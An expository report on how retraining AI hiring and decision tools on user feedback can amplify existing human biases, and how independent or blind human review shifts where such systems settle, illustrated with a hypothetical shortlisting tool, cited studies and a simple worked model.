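# Human review as a safeguard when user feedback makes AI systems copy the people they replace

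## What the feedback loop is and where human review enters it

Machine-learning systems now do part of the judging that employees used to do in lending, insurance, recruitment and other fields. Developers often build such a system by fitting a statistical model to records of past decisions, and they may keep adjusting it after release using end-user feedback, such as ratings, clicks, acceptances and corrections. Users mostly react to what the system shows them, so its outputs influence the data on which developers next train it, creating a feedback loop. If the users share the habits of the people who made the original decisions, each update can pull the system back towards those habits, including the mistaken ones. One safeguard is human review, in which someone other than the user who gave the feedback checks the system's outputs, training data or new versions.

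*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes algorithms that already scan résumés, predict job performance and draw up shortlists for human recruiters. The running example here is a hypothetical company that goes further. Its recruiters used to read every application and pass the promising ones to hiring managers, who head the teams with vacancies. A tool now does this instead. The company trained it on the recruiters' past choices and updates it every quarter using data on whether the hiring managers accept its suggestions.

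The company is invented, but parts of the arrangement are real. LinkedIn sells a Hiring Assistant that searches its members' profiles for candidates. According to Computer Weekly's *LinkedIn touts agentic AI to slash recruitment time*, the product is designed to carry a recruiter's preferences over from one search to the next, and LinkedIn claims it cuts the number of profiles recruiters review by 62%. Recruiters who review fewer profiles have fewer chances to notice whom the software left out.

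### Once round the loop

The loop begins with the company's archive of past applicants. For each one, it holds features (schooling, previous jobs, skills) and a label, which is the answer the model is trained to reproduce. Here the label is the recruiter's yes or no, which doesn't show whether the applicant could do the job. The model is a formula fitted to these pairs of features and labels. For a new vacancy, it ranks the applicants, and the hiring manager sees, for example, the top ten out of two hundred.

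The manager then interviews some of the suggested applicants and overrides other suggestions. An override is a person's decision to reject or change what the system recommended. Neither response is a clean measurement. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, point out that behavioural labels in recruitment mix up exposure, preference and qualification. Somebody who did not apply for a job may never have seen it, may not have wanted it, may have expected to fail or may have been unsuited. The employer's side has the same problem. If a manager does not respond to applicant number 140, that shows only that the tool ranked the applicant too low to appear.

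Managers change, too. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, treat an AI system and its users as coupled dynamical systems, in which the output of each is an input to the other and each carries an internal state from one step to the next. After a year of shortlists full of graduates from the same few universities, a manager may come to think that a good field of applicants looks like that.

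The loop closes when the company retrains the model at the end of the quarter, adding the managers' responses to the archive as new labels. The company might prefer to train on how well people did in the job, but Zhao and Wei observe that successful hires are sparse and come late, whereas clicks are frequent but weak evidence. After several rounds, the tool may rank people quite differently from its first version. This change is drift if it leads away from the standard the company set for the tool, but not if, for example, the tool begins to favour forklift licences because the warehouse job now requires one.

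### Skill and habit in the same record

The company wants the tool to imitate its recruiters in some ways. An experienced recruiter knows that a certain job title at a small firm covers more responsibility than the same title at a large one, and a tool that reproduces this judgment is useful. But the same recruiter may also mark down anyone with an employment gap, for reasons unrelated to the work, or score women lower than men with the same CV. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) lists predicting a candidate's success among the tasks that experts find very difficult and often get wrong. On that view, a pragmatic goal may be to improve experts' decisions rather than automate them.

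Skill and habit enter the archive in the same form. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) contains a simple model of this. Every applicant has a true label, and a biased manager turns each deserved yes for a member of group B into a no with some fixed probability. If that probability is 20% and 100 members of the group deserve a yes, the archive will show about 80 yeses. An unbiased manager would produce the same count if only 80 members deserved a yes.

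Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, give the general definition. Write $Y^*$ for what the company wants to know (can this person do the job?), $\tilde{Y}$ for the label in the archive and $G$ for the applicant's group. The archive has label bias if, for some group $g_0$,

$$P(Y^* = \tilde{Y} \mid G = g_0) \neq P(Y^* = \tilde{Y} \mid G \neq g_0),$$

that is, if the labels are right more often for one group than for everybody else. Since $Y^*$ is not in the archive, the presence of label bias "cannot be determined on the basis of data alone". Waiting for more data is no remedy either. In experiments on simulated and real data, Li and colleagues found that collecting further labels from a biased source can make the bias worse.

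A theorem about inferring people's goals from their behaviour supports the same conclusion. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person's behaviour $\pi$ into a goal $R$ and a planner $p$, the mixture of competence and error that turns the goal into action, so that $p(R) = \pi$. Some planner fits any combination of behaviour and goal, because a planner can ignore the goal and always produce $\pi$. Recruiters who pass over people with career gaps may want unbroken careers and be good at finding them, or they may want productive colleagues and misjudge who those are, and their choices would be the same in both cases. Preferring the simpler explanation does not settle which is true, because any reasonable account has a rival of about the same complexity with the opposite goal.

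Armstrong and Mindermann break the tie with a "normative assumption" about the goals or the errors that comes from somewhere other than the observations. Their theorem allows errors of any kind, so the company's real position is easier than the one the theorem describes. The company knows some things about its recruiters' task, for instance that an applicant's sex should make no difference. But that knowledge is already a standard from outside the loop, since it did not come from the archive.

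Performance in the job is another candidate for such a standard. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows mathematically that a model that predicts the human decision inherits the decision-maker's bias, whereas a model that predicts the later performance of those hired can reverse it. This is because a manager biased against a group hires only those members who impress in ways the records do not capture, so those hired do better than their CVs suggest, and the model rates the group more favourably. The reversal depends on an unbiased measure of performance, and the old bias returns if the company codes everyone it did not hire as a failure. The model in the running example inherits the bias, since both its original labels and its updates are human choices.

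The company can also have people label cases independently of the tool and its users, and keep those cases as reference data for training or testing. Agreement among more recruiters from the same department would be a poor substitute. Zhao and Wei warn that human judgments may reflect historical inequities.

### Which loops run through retraining

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort feedback loops by the part of the process that a decision flows back into. They distinguish five types, which look like this in hiring:

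- In a sampling feedback loop, decisions change who turns up next, as when members of a group that the tool seldom shortlists stop applying.
- In an individual feedback loop, decisions change the people themselves, as when rejected applicants go away and acquire a skill.
- In a feature feedback loop, decisions change what the records show about people and not the people, as when one successful shortlisting improves an applicant's profile for the next vacancy.
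- In an ML (machine learning) model feedback loop, decisions determine which cases enter the data for training or testing the next model, as when the company finds out about the skills only of the candidates it hired.
- In an outcome feedback loop, decisions alter the very result that the model has to predict, as when a place on the shortlist itself makes a manager more inclined to say yes.

Of the five types, the ML model loop and the outcome loop concern retraining on user feedback. The tool creates an ML model loop because its ranking determines which applicants receive a response at all. The outcome loop closes only if the altered result goes back into the system, for example as training data. In the running example it does, because the managers' acceptances are the new labels. The other types can operate at the same time and change the pool of applicants or their files. None of the five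 is harmful by definition. When Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users, the feature loop removed an initial measurement error against one group, while the outcome loop left the predictions for two groups wrong in opposite directions.

Their ML model loop concerns which cases get a label. With the shortlisting tool, the label itself may also be wrong, and research on repeated retraining helps only indirectly with that problem. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a remedy for bias while the model kept updating. Of those, 22 dealt with recommender systems. A company that wants good employees cannot treat its managers' approval as close to the goal, the way a film service can treat its viewers' enjoyment.

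### Three directions of drift

The system drifts towards its users when they share a preference that the company's standard does not include. Suppose the hiring managers reject applicants over fifty slightly more often than the CVs warrant. The updates then push those applicants down the ranking, even if the recruiters who made the original archive had no such habit.

A system can drift towards its own earlier outputs even if nobody has a preference for them. If busy managers accept whatever is on the list, their feedback copies the tool's last ranking. Psychologists call the underlying tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it automation bias. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) describes the danger for people who mark up clinical notes to create training data. Annotators who rely too heavily on a model's suggestions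 feed the model its own outputs, and it can become more confident in its errors. In the image-classification experiments of *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), accuracy rose while a bias in the labels grew, so overall accuracy may not reveal the problem.

A company that sees a 95% acceptance rate may not be able to tell whether the tool now matches the managers' taste, the managers have stopped reading the shortlists, or the shortlists are good.

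Once reviewers' corrections enter the training data, the system can start to copy the reviewers, because a small team that checks thousands of cases leaves its own habits in the labels. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) tested language models of that period on examples from annotators whose work was absent from the training data, and accuracy on one question-answering data set fell by up to 23 points. This result makes it plausible that a system would copy its reviewers, but it is weak evidence of how strong the effect would be, because those annotators wrote the examples and did not review a system's outputs.

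### Where review can enter

Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* defines human-in-the-loop systems broadly, as ones in which people may give guidance, correct errors or make final decisions. The hiring manager is already in the loop by that definition. Review in the narrower sense needs someone else, because the manager's judgment is part of what needs checking. This difference affects how to read vendors' assurances, such as the statement by LinkedIn's vice-president for engineering to Computer Weekly that the recruiter makes the final decision. That gives a person control over each choice, but if those choices also steer later searches, they are feedback and need review too.

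In the most familiar form of review, a person checks a single output, such as a shortlist or a rejected application, before the company acts on it. A correction helps the affected applicant at once, but it doesn't change the model unless the company stores the override as a label for the next update. Patterns are also hard to see in single cases, because the rejection of one 54-year-old may be defensible on its own.

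A reviewer can also check the retraining data later, before the managers' responses are used to train the next version. The reviewer can relabel doubtful cases, remove some or add new ones, including applicants whom no manager ever saw. One way to find such applicants is a random audit, which draws cases by chance whether or not anyone has complained. These corrections can affect every later shortlist, but they come too late for the people the tool has already turned down.

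Reviewers can also examine a new version before release, compare it with the current one and hold it back. The comparison makes the pattern visible, for instance as a falling share of over-fifties in the top ten. LinkedIn has a team that tests such products for gender and demographic bias before they go into production. But if a company draws its test cases from its managers' past responses, a version that copies the managers will pass. Stoecker and colleagues note that putting user feedback into the test set reinforces bias in the evaluation. They also point to simulations in which remedies that worked at first failed after many rounds of retraining, so one successful test does not cover later versions.

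At any point in the loop, human review may correct the drift or only add another source of imitation. Reviewer dependence measures how far a reviewer's judgment moves towards the output being checked, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (wholly). It could be high for a reviewer who spent ten years in the company's recruiting department and opens each file with the tool's score at the top. Where that reviewer departs from the score, the departure may follow the department's old habits. A colleague who uses blind review, judging the application without seeing the score, and then compares it with the results of a work test adds information the loop lacked. Many arrangements will fall between these two, and where the tool's rankings settle then depends on how much weight retraining gives to the managers, the reviewers and the tool's own past rankings.

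## How users' feedback pulls a system towards existing judgments

Suppose nobody reviews the shortlisting tool, and the managers' responses go straight into each quarterly update. Researchers have studied each step of this loop, but mostly separately and mostly outside hiring. Their results suggest that the tool could end up with stronger tendencies than the recruiters had.

### From a slight bias to a strong one

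Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, starting with a task that has a right answer. Fifty people each saw 100 arrays of twelve faces, for half a second per array, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces were blends of sad and happy expressions, and exactly half the arrays were more sad. Bias here is the share of "more sad" answers minus one half:

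$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i - 0.5,$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ was "more sad" and 0 if it was "more happy". The participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 0.03.

The researchers then trained an image classifier, a convolutional neural network, on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays. It classified 65% of them as more sad. When they trained the same network on the correct answers instead, it was right 96% of the time and had almost no bias.

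Two further training runs help explain the jump from 53% to 65%. In one, the researchers switched 3% of the correct labels to "more sad", and the network's bias stayed at 3%. In the other, they used random labels, 53% of them "more sad", and the network classified every array as more sad. Training rewards correct guesses, and when a picture gives no information about its label, the more common label is always the guess most likely to be correct. The participants' answers, which were correct 63% of the time, fell between these two cases.

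Recruiters' choices are probably noisy too, at least for middling applicants. If so, a preference that changes only a few of the recruiters' decisions could change most of the tool's.

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto illustrate the same mechanism with photographs of women who work in healthcare. Suppose twice as many are labelled nurses as doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A model that always picks the more likely label marks everyone as a nurse and is right two thirds of the time. If the model instead behaves like a sampler, it labels a random two thirds as nurses, which preserves the original proportions but is right only five times in nine. A shortlisting tool that always puts the highest score first resembles the first model.

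### What users approve

In the next stage of the face experiment, new participants judged each array themselves, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They changed their answer 0.3% of the time when the network's answer matched theirs and 33% of the time when it differed.

If Glickman and Sharot had used the final answers as feedback for an update, most of those labels would have repeated what the participants already thought. In the hiring company, if a manager and a tool were both biased towards certain universities, the manager would accept a long run of the tool's recommendations.

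People also changed their answers more often when they believed the other answers came from a machine. Participants who saw another person's answers changed their own in 11% of disagreements. The figure rose to 32% when the researchers presented human answers as an AI's. It was 17% when they presented the network's answers as a person's.

All this applies only to cases that the tool shows to someone. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme example from research on policing: if a city allocates patrols solely by the crimes that patrols discover, it eventually sends all of them to one district where the crime rate is slightly higher.

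### What users learn from the system

So far the users' own opinions have stayed fixed, but in the face experiment they changed. Before working with the network, the participants in this stage called 49.9% of the arrays more sad. While working with it, they did so 56.3% of the time, rising from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. These figures count only the answers people gave before they saw the network's answer to that array, so the participants had learned to judge differently rather than copying the network's answers.

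Practice alone removed much of people's bias. The original fifty participants answered "more sad" 57% of the time in their first block and 52% after that. People also did not teach one another to be more biased. Glickman and Sharot repeated the chain with a second group of people in place of the network. After studying the first group's answers, the second group answered "more sad" 55% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the first group's 53%. A third group that worked with the second group's answers showed no learned bias.

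This is good evidence for one pass, from people to a model and then to new people. The researchers did not retrain the network on the last group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a second pass would add. Also, few people would strongly defend a judgment made from a half-second look at some faces, whereas a hiring manager has opinions about applicants and has to work with whoever gets the job.

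Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested a case closer to the running example. Their 528 participants chose job candidates with help from simulated AI systems that had different levels of racial bias. According to a University of Washington summary, people showed little bias when they chose without suggestions, but mirrored the system's bias when they received them. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that participants selected the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) write in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that participants resisted only when the bias was extreme and unmistakable.

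These participants could see the recommendation when they chose, so the result may reflect momentary deference rather than a lasting change of mind. The distinction matters for the managers but not for the next update, because the company stores the choice either way.

Seeing AI-generated images can be enough to shift people's judgments. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. A hundred participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from sets of six faces, before and after seeing either these images or abstract patterns. Participants initially chose white men about 32% of the time. They did so more often after seeing the generated images, but not after seeing the patterns.

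Professional training may not prevent this kind of learning. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. People can also misjudge how much an algorithm has influenced them. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, participants reported that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had shifted their judgments equally. A company will therefore not learn much by asking its managers whether the tool has changed their standards.

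### What retraining does with the results

Adam and colleagues simulated what happens once such decisions become labels. They used records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom died, and a model that predicts death. In their scenario, the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctor believes it and gives palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The record then shows the prediction as correct. In hiring, the equivalent is a manager accepting an unsuitable applicant because the tool suggested them.

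Write $y$ for what would have happened without the model (1 for death, 0 for survival), $\hat{y}$ for the prediction and $\tilde{y}$ for the label that enters the training data. Their rule amounts to

$$\tilde{y} = \max(y,\; z\hat{y}),$$

where $z$ is 1 if the clinician trusts the model in this case and 0 if not. A trusted false alarm turns a 0 into a 1, and every other label stays correct. With full trust, the false positive rate (the share of survivors whom the model expects to die) climbed with update after update from its starting level of 20%.

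AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, did not reveal the problem. It stayed flat because the patients' order hardly changed, even as the model classified more and more of them as dying.

In the simulation, when Adam and colleagues updated a model on clean labels, it did much better over the years than a model they had trained once and left alone. When they updated it on contaminated labels, it did worse than the model left alone. A company that never retrains its tool therefore misses real changes in the work, but retraining on its users' decisions may give even worse results.

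The errors grew more slowly when simulated clinicians trusted the model less, following it only 50–90% of the time. Adam and colleagues also simulated clinicians whose trust fell as the model's false positive rate rose. This slowed the growth for one type of model but not for another, whose error rate rose on new data but still looked fine on the old data. Even these clinicians had an error rate from uncontaminated data, which the managers in the running example don't have. The managers may not even know what has changed. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this update opacity: users cannot understand how or why an update altered a system's behaviour.

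A sequel, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), mostly assumes the worst case, in which every false positive becomes a label. A deteriorating model can appear stable or even improving when it is measured against the contaminated labels. The silent trials that hospitals often use to test a model cannot reveal this problem, because clinicians do not see the predictions and so cannot act on them.

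The sequel also tested some design choices:

- Large neural networks deteriorated faster than a simple statistical model when the initial false positive rate was 20%, because they had the capacity to fit the wrong labels. At 10% there was no clear difference.
- Frequent updates did no extra harm as long as the developers kept all the old data. They did considerable harm when each update discarded the oldest records.
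- Correcting half of the model's false positives at random protected it better than adjusting its threshold so that it made half as many.

Keeping the old data is less reassuring in hiring. The original labels in these simulations were clean, but the company's archive contains the recruiters' habits. Keeping that data for longer would slow the tool's drift towards the managers' judgments by holding it closer to the recruiters' judgments.

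Corrupted labels are hard to remove afterwards. On a set of credit records, none of the automatic methods that the 2022 study tried could find the labels the model had corrupted better than chance. A cruder remedy, dropping every new case that the model had classified as positive, worked best on the hospital data. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, which deals with a model in clinical use, likewise suggests removing outcomes that the model may have influenced. For the shortlisting tool, this could mean discarding nearly all the managers' acceptances, because the tool had recommended almost everyone they accepted.

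Both simulations represent clinicians by a probability of agreeing with the model. They show how quickly errors would accumulate at a given level of trust, but real clinicians might trust the model more often when it is right.

There is little evidence on whether remedies last, even for recommender systems, which are routinely retrained on clicks. Stoecker and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested on past data without updating the model. Of the 24 studies in their own review, 14 relied on simulation alone, and 13 measured only performance, such as click rates, not fairness.

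Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that the loop already runs through large language models, including by way of feedback data, and that bias compounds from one generation to the next. The studies they cite do find stronger biases in some later models. But successive models differ in many ways, and the commentary doesn't separate the effect of users' feedback from the rest. (Chatbots trained on user ratings are a case of their own, because the users there are judging answers addressed to themselves.)

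### How far the drift can go

*Data Feedback Loops* offers a way to put a limit on it. Taori and Hashimoto choose a bias statistic $\phi$, which scores one property of a labelled case, for example 1 if the label is "female" and 0 if it is "male". They then compare the average score of the original human labels with that of the model's labels after $t$ rounds:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x,y) - \phi(x,f_t(x))\big]\,\right|,$$

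where $x$ is the case, $y$ the human label and $f_t(x)$ the model's label. In every round the training data gain $m$ cases that people labelled without the model and $k$ cases that the model labelled. Suppose that, on average, the model's labels never differ from its current training data by more than $\delta$ on this statistic, and that $\delta$ does not grow as the data accumulate. Then the gap can never exceed

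$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta,$$

however many rounds follow. The model adds at most $\delta$ to the bias of its data each time, while the fresh human labels keep pulling the data back. This is why a model whose outputs resemble samples from its training data stays more stable: its $\delta$ is small.

Two experiments with image models show the difference. In the first, half the images were of dogs, and the classifier nearly reproduced that share. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, its share of "dog" answers had risen by 0.8 percentage points. The second experiment used photographs of activities, and about 70% of their labels were female. The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, so $\delta$ was about 20 points. With 80% of new labels from the model, $(m+k)/m$ is 5 and the limit is 100 points, which is too high to constrain the result. After 16 rounds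 the model predicted "female" 97% of the time.

The text experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and are best read as one source of the idea. When the model chose its words partly at random, the average number of quotation marks per text, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely text instead, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7.

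With the shortlisting tool, every manager judges applicants whom the tool has already selected, so arguably no label arises without it, which would make $m$ zero and the bound infinite. Random selection among close candidates would reduce $\delta$, but Adam and colleagues doubt that clinicians would trust a model that treats two similar patients differently by chance, and applicants might object as well. Stability here also means staying close to the original human labels, so a perfectly stable tool would preserve the recruiters' prejudice against career gaps at its original strength.

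Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, treat the matter more generally. They write each round of training and use as a mapping that turns one probability distribution into the next:

$$f_{t+1} = D_t(f_t).$$

Here $f_t$ can stand for the distribution of the model's errors, as measured on the data available in round $t$. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the errors either shrink towards zero or spread out without bound. In its simplest example of shrinking, the errors after $t$ rounds are $t$ times smaller than at the start, so a standard deviation of 5 becomes 0.5 by round ten.

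Shrinking errors may mean only that the model is getting better at predicting itself, because the data increasingly consist of its own predictions. Veprikov and colleagues associate this limit with heavy use of the predictions and close adherence to them. Their experiments on two synthetic data sets matched the theory. A company can't tell from the theorem which limit applies to it, if either does, and would have to measure how its own error distribution changes.

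A system can also stop drifting while its predictions are still wrong. This happened in the simulated outcome loop, where, according to Baumann, each recommendation raised the probability of a positive response by 20% and each rejection lowered it by the same amount. The model began without bias, but its errors grew for about 10,000 steps before settling, with predictions roughly 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other. A company that checked only for continuing change would not detect these errors once they had settled.

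### When the loop does not amplify bias

People's judgment can improve when they learn from a system. Glickman and Sharot had 120 people estimate what percentage of the dots in a moving cloud were travelling to the right, and showed them an algorithm's answer after each estimate. Participants' average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points when the algorithm was always correct, and by 3.6 points in a longer follow-up with 50 people. When the algorithm overstated the share by 25 points on average, their overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, and it reached 5.0 in the longer version. A third algorithm, whose errors were as large as the biased one's but in no consistent direction, caused no significant bias. So if the shortlisting tool recognises good applicants, the managers may learn to recognise them too, which would improve their feedback.

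The loop is also much weaker if the labels don't come from the users. Updating on clean labels helped in the hospital simulations, and the face classifier had almost no bias when it learned from correct answers. In hiring, the label could be the score on a work test that somebody marks without knowing the tool's ranking.

Even an outcome that is independent of users' opinions can mislead a new model if it depends on how users acted on the system's advice. Suppose a hospital model correctly identifies a patient at high risk, and the staff then prevent the crisis. The data now contain a patient with every warning sign who stayed well, and a new model may learn that the signs are harmless. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses this effect, and the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes such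 models as victims of their own success. The retrained model is wrong, but its error contradicts the system's earlier predictions, so this loop does not amplify them.

Disagreement among users can help as well. If one manager favours applicants from large firms and another favours applicants from start-ups, their preferences partly cancel in the training data. But some shared preference usually remains, and the experiment with random labels shows that even a slight one can sway the system. If managers choosing between pairs of equally qualified applicants pick the younger one 53 times out of 100, they disagree almost as much as people can. A tool that always ranks the likelier choice first would still put the younger applicant on top in every pair.

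## How review changes where the system ends up

Without review, retraining moves the shortlisting tool towards the habits the hiring managers share. Reviewers add a second set of judgments to the training data. Their effect depends on what share of the labels they supply, how biased they are and how closely they follow the tool's output.

### A model with a single number

The model below is this report's own illustration, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic. It tracks one number, $b$, the tool's unfair gap in shortlisting rates. If the tool shortlists 30% of suitable applicants under fifty and 20% of equally suitable applicants over fifty, $b$ is 10 percentage points. Without the tool, the managers would produce a gap of $u$ points and the reviewers a gap of $h$ points.

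The managers do see the tool's ranking, though. Let $a$ be their dependence on it, from 0 (they ignore it) to 1 (they copy it). The gap in their labels is then $(1-a)u + ab$, partly their own and partly the tool's. If $d$ is reviewer dependence, the gap in the reviewers' labels is $(1-d)h + db$. The company replaces a share $p$ of the managers' feedback with reviewers' labels, on randomly chosen cases, and gives the new data a weight of $L$ in the update. The next version's gap is

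$$b_{\text{new}} = (1-L)\,b + L\big[(1-p)\big((1-a)u + ab\big) + p\big((1-d)h + db\big)\big].$$

The tool stops changing when $b_{\text{new}}$ equals $b$. Solving for that value gives the end point:

$$b^{*} = \frac{(1-p)(1-a)\,u + p(1-d)\,h}{(1-p)(1-a) + p(1-d)}.$$

This is a weighted average of the two groups' own gaps. A group's weight is its share of the labels multiplied by the part of its judgment that doesn't come from the tool. $L$ has dropped out, so it affects how fast the tool reaches the end point but not the end point itself.

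Suppose the managers' own gap is 10 points, the reviewers' is 2, and the managers' dependence is 0.5.

| Reviewers' share of labels | Reviewer dependence | Final gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10.0 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 9.3 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| 20% | 0 (blind review) | 7.3 |
| 60% | 0 (blind review) | 4.0 |
| 100% | 0 (blind review) | 2.0 |

With blind review of a fifth of the cases, the calculation is $(4 + 0.4)/(0.4 + 0.2) \approx 7.3$. The blind reviewers supply 20% of the labels but have a third of the weight, because half of what the managers contribute repeats the tool's own ranking. Reviewers who mostly follow the tool's output have only an eleventh of the weight.

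Blind review works better when managers defer more to the tool. If their dependence were 0.9, the same 20% of blind labels would bring the final gap down to 4.3 points. Managers who copy the tool add little of their own to the data, so the reviewers' independent labels have more influence.

When reviewers supply few labels, their independence matters more than their fairness. Switching from a dependence of 0.8 to blind review lowers the final gap by 1.9 points. Replacing the blind reviewers with perfectly fair ones, whose own gap is zero, would lower it by another 0.7 points. The reviewers' own gap becomes the main limit only when they supply most of the labels.

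If reviewers label everything, the system ends up at the same 2 points for any dependence below 1, but higher dependence makes it get there more slowly. With $L = 0.5$, blind reviewers halve the remaining distance every quarter, while reviewers with a dependence of 0.8 reduce it by a tenth.

A single update can mislead a company about the effect of review. Suppose the tool's gap is 4 points, $L$ is 0.5 and a fifth of the labels come from blind review. The managers' labels have a gap of 7 points (halfway between their own 10 and the tool's 4) and the reviewers' labels have a gap of 2, so the new data have a gap of $0.8 \times 7 + 0.2 \times 2 = 6$. The updated tool's gap is 5, halfway between 4 and 6. The gap has risen even though the reviewers are fairer than the tool, but without them it would have risen to 5.5.

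### Forecasting the end point

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a general version of this arithmetic. The outcome on which a model trains has a part that doesn't depend on the model, $\alpha f^*$, and a part that repeats the model's last prediction $f_t$ with strength $\beta$. Retraining then gives

$$f_{t+1} = \alpha f^* + \beta f_t,$$

which settles at $\alpha f^*/(1-\beta)$ if $\beta$ lies between $-1$ and 1. In the blind-review example, the part of the new labels that is independent of the tool is 4.4 points and the feedback strength is 0.4, so the end point is again $4.4/0.6$, or 7.3.

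Hardt calls the independent part a stable signal and gives the quality of a video as an example. Even if a click is 90% due to the display ranking and 10% due to quality, a suitably controlled retraining process eventually ranks items by quality. This is less reassuring in hiring, where the independent part is whatever the managers and reviewers themselves bring to the files, including any prejudice against older applicants.

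The company could calculate the end point after two updates, using the gaps from three successive versions. In the example, the gap goes from 4 to 5 and then to 5.7. The second change is 0.7 times the first, so the end point is $(5 - 0.7 \times 4)/(1 - 0.7)$, or about 7.3. The method needs very precise measurements. If the company measured the last gap as 5.8 instead of 5.7, the forecast would jump to 9. Hardt also shows that the calculation needs further assumptions if the environment or people's reactions change between updates.

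Under the same theory, errors take much longer to shrink if developers keep old data. Suppose a fifth of the new training data in each round is fresh and correct, and the rest comes from the latest model. If the developers discard earlier rounds, the error falls to a tenth of its initial size in about ten rounds. If they keep everything, the error after $t$ rounds is roughly proportional to $t^{-0.2}$, and falling to a tenth takes on the order of 100,000 rounds. Old data slowed the damage in the hospital simulations of Adam and colleagues, but it would also slow the reviewers' corrections.

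The linear model has only one end point because, in it, people's dependence on the tool doesn't vary with the quality of its output. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) drop that assumption in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*. They plot a curve of the quality of the decisions people make with a model's help against the quality of the model itself. The next version is better if people improve on the model's answers and worse if they degrade them. Quality stops changing when people's decisions are exactly as good as the model's. The curve can have several such points, some of them poor, and a company that judges its model by its agreement with human decisions can't tell which one it has reached.

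Sühr and colleagues estimated part of such a curve by recruiting 1,408 people to solve packing puzzles, choosing from 18 items to get the most value within a weight limit. The models' suggestions were worth between 72% and 92% of the best possible solution. People reached 89% with the weakest model's suggestions and about 93% with the strongest model's. That 93% was not clearly better than the strongest model's own 92%, so the projected end point is about 92%. The researchers also tested bonuses of up to 20 pence per percentage point, without model suggestions, and these made no measurable difference.

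The researchers projected the end point and didn't retrain the models on the participants' answers. Some participants submitted a solution that was worse than the suggestion on their screen, even though the puzzle displayed the value of each solution. A hiring manager has no such display. For medical diagnosis, Sühr and colleagues recommend that outside experts confirm the labels before a company trains on them.

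The simulated outcome loop settled on wrong predictions, and stable training can be just as misleading. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes an image classifier whose training labels partly depended on its own predictions. Its training error rose briefly, then fell and stayed low, while its accuracy on clean test images declined overall.

### Retraining on checked data

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a verifier must approve each artificial example before it enters the training data. Their model is a linear regression, $y = x^{\top}\theta^* + \xi$, in which $x$ holds the features of a case, $\theta^*$ the true weights of those features and $\xi$ random noise. The developers estimate the weights from a small set of real data. They then generate artificial cases from the fitted model, pass them to the verifier,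 retrain on the approved ones and repeat.

The verifier may be a person or another model. It has its own belief about the weights, $\theta_c$, and approves a case if

$$|y - x^{\top}\theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c,$$

that is, if the answer is close enough to what the verifier would expect. Here $r$ sets how strict the verifier is and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^*$.

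The central theorem concerns $D_k$, the expected squared distance between the model's estimate after $k$ rounds and the verifier's belief. For a suitably designed retraining process there is a constant $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that

$$D_k \le \rho^{2k} D_0 + m\sigma^2 \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\rho^{2i-1}}{n_{k-i}},$$

where $m$ is the number of features, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise and $n_j$ the number of approved cases per feature direction in round $j$. The first term is the initial distance, which shrinks every round. The second is sampling error, which disappears if the number of approved cases keeps growing. The model therefore converges to $\theta_c$, which Yi and colleagues call the verifier's "knowledge center", whether or not that is the truth.

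If the verifier is unbiased, the model keeps improving until it reaches the true weights. A strongly biased verifier makes the model worse. With a mildly biased verifier, the model improves at first because the filter removes random errors, but then levels off or gets worse because of the verifier's bias. Yi and colleagues consider this the most realistic case. It could easily mislead a company that tried out a new review team for two or three quarters, because the gains appear before the harm does.

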